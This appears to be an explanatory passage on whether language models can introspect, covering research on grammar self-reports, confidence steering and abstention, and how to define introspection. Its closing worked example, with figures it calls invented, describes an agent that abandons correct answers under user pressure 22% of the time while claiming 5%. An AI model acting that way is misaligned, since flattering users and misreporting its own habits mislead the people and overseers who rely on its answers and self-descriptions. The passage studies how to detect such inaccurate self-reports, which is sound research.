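Researchers can also check a self-report against a state the model already has. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can compare what it says about two sentences with the probabilities it gives them. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made this comparison for 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

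They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The direct measure of a model's preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model gives each sentence. If it finds the correct sentence 20 times as likely as the other, the preference is log 20, or about 3. For the reported preference, the researchers asked questions such as which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

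The models did well both on direct questions about grammar and on a measure of the preferences they use when writing, but the two measures often gave different results for the same pair of sentences. Agreement beyond chance was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model can therefore answer grammar questions correctly without using the preferences that guide its writing.

Song and colleagues then checked whether each model's answers tracked its own probabilities better than those of other models. The important comparisons were between very similar models, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting weights. This avoided a weakness in Binder and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o and Llama, which differ so much that the differences might explain a model's advantage in predicting itself. Once the researchers accounted for similarity, models had no detectable advantage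 in tracking their own probabilities. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, led to the same conclusion.

Comparing a model with a near twin makes the test strict but leaves little room for an advantage to appear. If two models' direct preferences correlate at 0.95, one model's perfect reports of its own preferences would correlate at 1 with those preferences and at 0.95 with its twin's. The low agreement between the models' answers and their probabilities is therefore stronger evidence against accurate access. Song and colleagues did not train the models to report their probabilities, so the results don't rule out that the models could learn to.

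### Changing a model's confidence

A self-model has to contain information that the agent uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain from answering.

Researchers gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which its confidence had been low. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

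The researchers tested whether confidence affects abstention by changing Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They took the model's average activity on 25 questions it had answered confidently and subtracted its average activity on 25 it had answered with little confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference didn't simply reflect whether Gemma knew the answer. Gemma abstained on 7.0% of new questions when they added this pattern to its activity at full strength, and on 66.5% when they subtracted it. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as confidence went up, because Gemma was answering many questions it would otherwise have declined.

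The result is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers defined confidence in this experiment as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstain option. Their pattern may therefore have contained a direct push away from abstaining. They also calculated that 67% of the effect came from confidence moving between abstaining and answering, but this measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstain option, which is nearly the same thing as the choice they were trying to explain.

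Stated confidence is more relevant to self-reports. Kumaran and colleagues separately showed each model its answer and asked how sure it was. These reports helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities, but they were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also isolated a pattern in Gemma 4 31B that was linked to stated confidence but independent of the probability-based measure. Pushing this pattern towards low confidence made the model abstain more, while pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained.

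When a model says "I'm 90% sure," the report can help a user predict whether the model will commit to an answer, even if its chance of being right is not 90%. To decide whether to trust the answer, the user still needs to compare such reports with the model's success rate.

### What deserves to be called introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan require only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. They reject one report from Google's Gemini, which wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times. Gemini couldn't have done that, and was most plausibly imitating how people describe writing. They accept reports in which Gemini correctly estimates its sampling temperature from its own text, because the temperature affects the text on which Gemini bases its estimate.

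Lindsey's internality criterion rules out the temperature case because the temperature estimate depends on text that anyone could read. *Latent Introspection* also requires that the information be unavailable to third parties without special access. Comșa and Shanahan's definition is enough for someone who only wants a true report.

Researchers also disagree about whether noticing a disturbance is enough to count as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes Singh and colleagues' objection that an injected concept might only trigger general anomaly detection. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own processing. The paper argues that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't merely translate the change into an answer.

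Another objection is that models can't reliably distinguish an injected concept from a matching change to their input text. *Latent Introspection* answers that changing the input text also changes the internal activity, so the model may have access to the change and be confused only about its source. People may have a similar problem. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with a 1977 account by psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which they interpret as saying that people detect something real in their own thinking and then make up what it was.

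### Testing a claim about a habit

A model that detected every injected concept could still be unable to report accurately how often it gives in to users, because an injection changes one state at one moment, whereas a habit is a rate across many conversations. Researchers can test self-reports about habits in a similar way to concept injection, by changing the habit and checking whether the self-report changes with it.

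Take the claim "I rarely change a correct answer under pressure." The figures in this example are invented.

1. Turn the claim into a number. "Rarely" could mean 1% or 20%, so the researcher asks the agent, in a fresh conversation, how many of 100 correct exam answers it would change if a user insisted on a particular wrong option. The agent says 5. The researcher records the model version, the prompt and the exact wording of the user's objection.
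2. Measure the rate. The researcher takes 400 questions that the agent has answered correctly and has a simulated user object each time. The agent changes 88 answers, or 22%. With 400 trials the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the claim of 5% is wrong. The researcher also asks the agent to answer again without any objection. It changes 3% of its answers, so chance explains little of the 22%.
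3. Run the generic-subject control. The researcher asks the same question about AI agents in general, keeping the length and wording as close as possible, and the agent says 20. One pair of answers can't establish which is more informative about this agent. The researcher therefore repeats both questions for several kinds of pressure, such as polite doubt, anger and a claim to be a professor, and checks which set of answers rises and falls with the measured rates.
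4. Change the habit without describing it. The researcher fine-tunes one copy of the agent on conversations in which an assistant gives up correct answers, and another on conversations in which it keeps them. None of the conversations mentions how often the assistant does this.
5. Measure again. The researcher puts both questions to each copy and tests its behaviour on new exam questions.

| Version of the agent | Rate it states for itself | Rate it states for AI agents in general | Measured rate |
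|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 20% | 22% |
| Trained to give in | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Trained to hold firm | 5% | 20% | 6% |

The copy trained to hold firm now reports its own rate almost exactly right, but only because its behaviour moved to the rate it was already reporting. The copy trained to give in still reports that same rate, which is wrong by 40 points. If the three versions had instead reported rates of 20%, 40% and 8% for themselves, while their answers about AI agents in general stayed at 20%, their reports would have followed their behaviour, which would be good evidence of grounding. To test for privileged access as well, the researcher could show another model the training conversations and ask it to predict the new rates.

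A developer could also correct the original agent by writing the measured 22% into its prompt. The agent would then state 22%, but seeing that figure might make it more careful, so that it changes only 12% of its correct answers. The developer would then have to update the prompt and measure again until the stated and measured rates differ by less than the margin of error.

The developer should also test how the agent responds when the user is right, because the original claim would be true of an agent that never changes any answer. If the original agent accepted 80% of valid corrections and the copy trained to hold firm accepted only 30%, the training would have made the self-description more accurate but the agent less useful.
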